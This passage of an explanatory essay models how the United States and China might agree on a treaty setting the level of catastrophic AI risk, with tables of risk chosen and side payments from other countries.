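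Even if a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. A pause also reduces the danger for good only if someone deals with what comes after it. A two-year pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish can make the other's AI safe, but only to 79% if the follower goes on developing its own system afterwards.

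### The best deal for two powers

Third countries have no payoffs in Gan's model, so the two powers agree on whatever suits them both. Nordhaus finds the same limitation in climate treaties. Under his simplest assumptions, a group of countries with 40% of the world's output would cut emissions only 40% as much as is best for the world.

In the basic model, suppose that the United States and China would each receive 40% of the benefits of AI, and that each country's share of the harm equals its share of the world's population. Together they would have 80% of the benefits and 21% of the harm. On the same square-root curve, they would jointly choose the risk in the second row.

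| Who chooses | Benefit share | Harm share | Risk chosen | Net gain to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 0.4 | 0.04 | 9% | −7.2 |
| United States and China together | 0.8 | 0.21 | 1.3% | −0.6 |
| The whole world | 1 | 1 | 0.09% | 0.09 |

The joint choice is still about 15 times as risky as the world's optimum, and the world would be better off if nobody built anything. But it achieves 90% of the improvement that moving from 9% to 0.09% would bring. A treaty between two powers could therefore be well worth having even if they ignored everyone else. The United States would lose 0.14 by accepting it and China would gain 0.86, so China would have to offer something in return, such as money, trade or limits on its own weapons. (The talks that the two governments began in 2026 have not reached this kind of bargaining.)

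The two powers would choose the level of risk that is best for the world if they kept only 21% of the benefits, matching their share of the world's population. If they expected to keep less, they would be too cautious. Sharing AI's benefits could therefore correct the level of risk allowed by a treaty between them, as well as persuade other countries to join it.

Other countries could also pay the two powers to reduce the risk further. Moving from 1.3% to 0.09% would leave the two powers 0.15 worse off and everyone else 0.86 better off. India, with about 17% of the world's people, would gain about 0.19, just enough to compensate the two powers by itself. Every other country would need others to share the payment, and would have to trust two governments that had already agreed on the risk they preferred.
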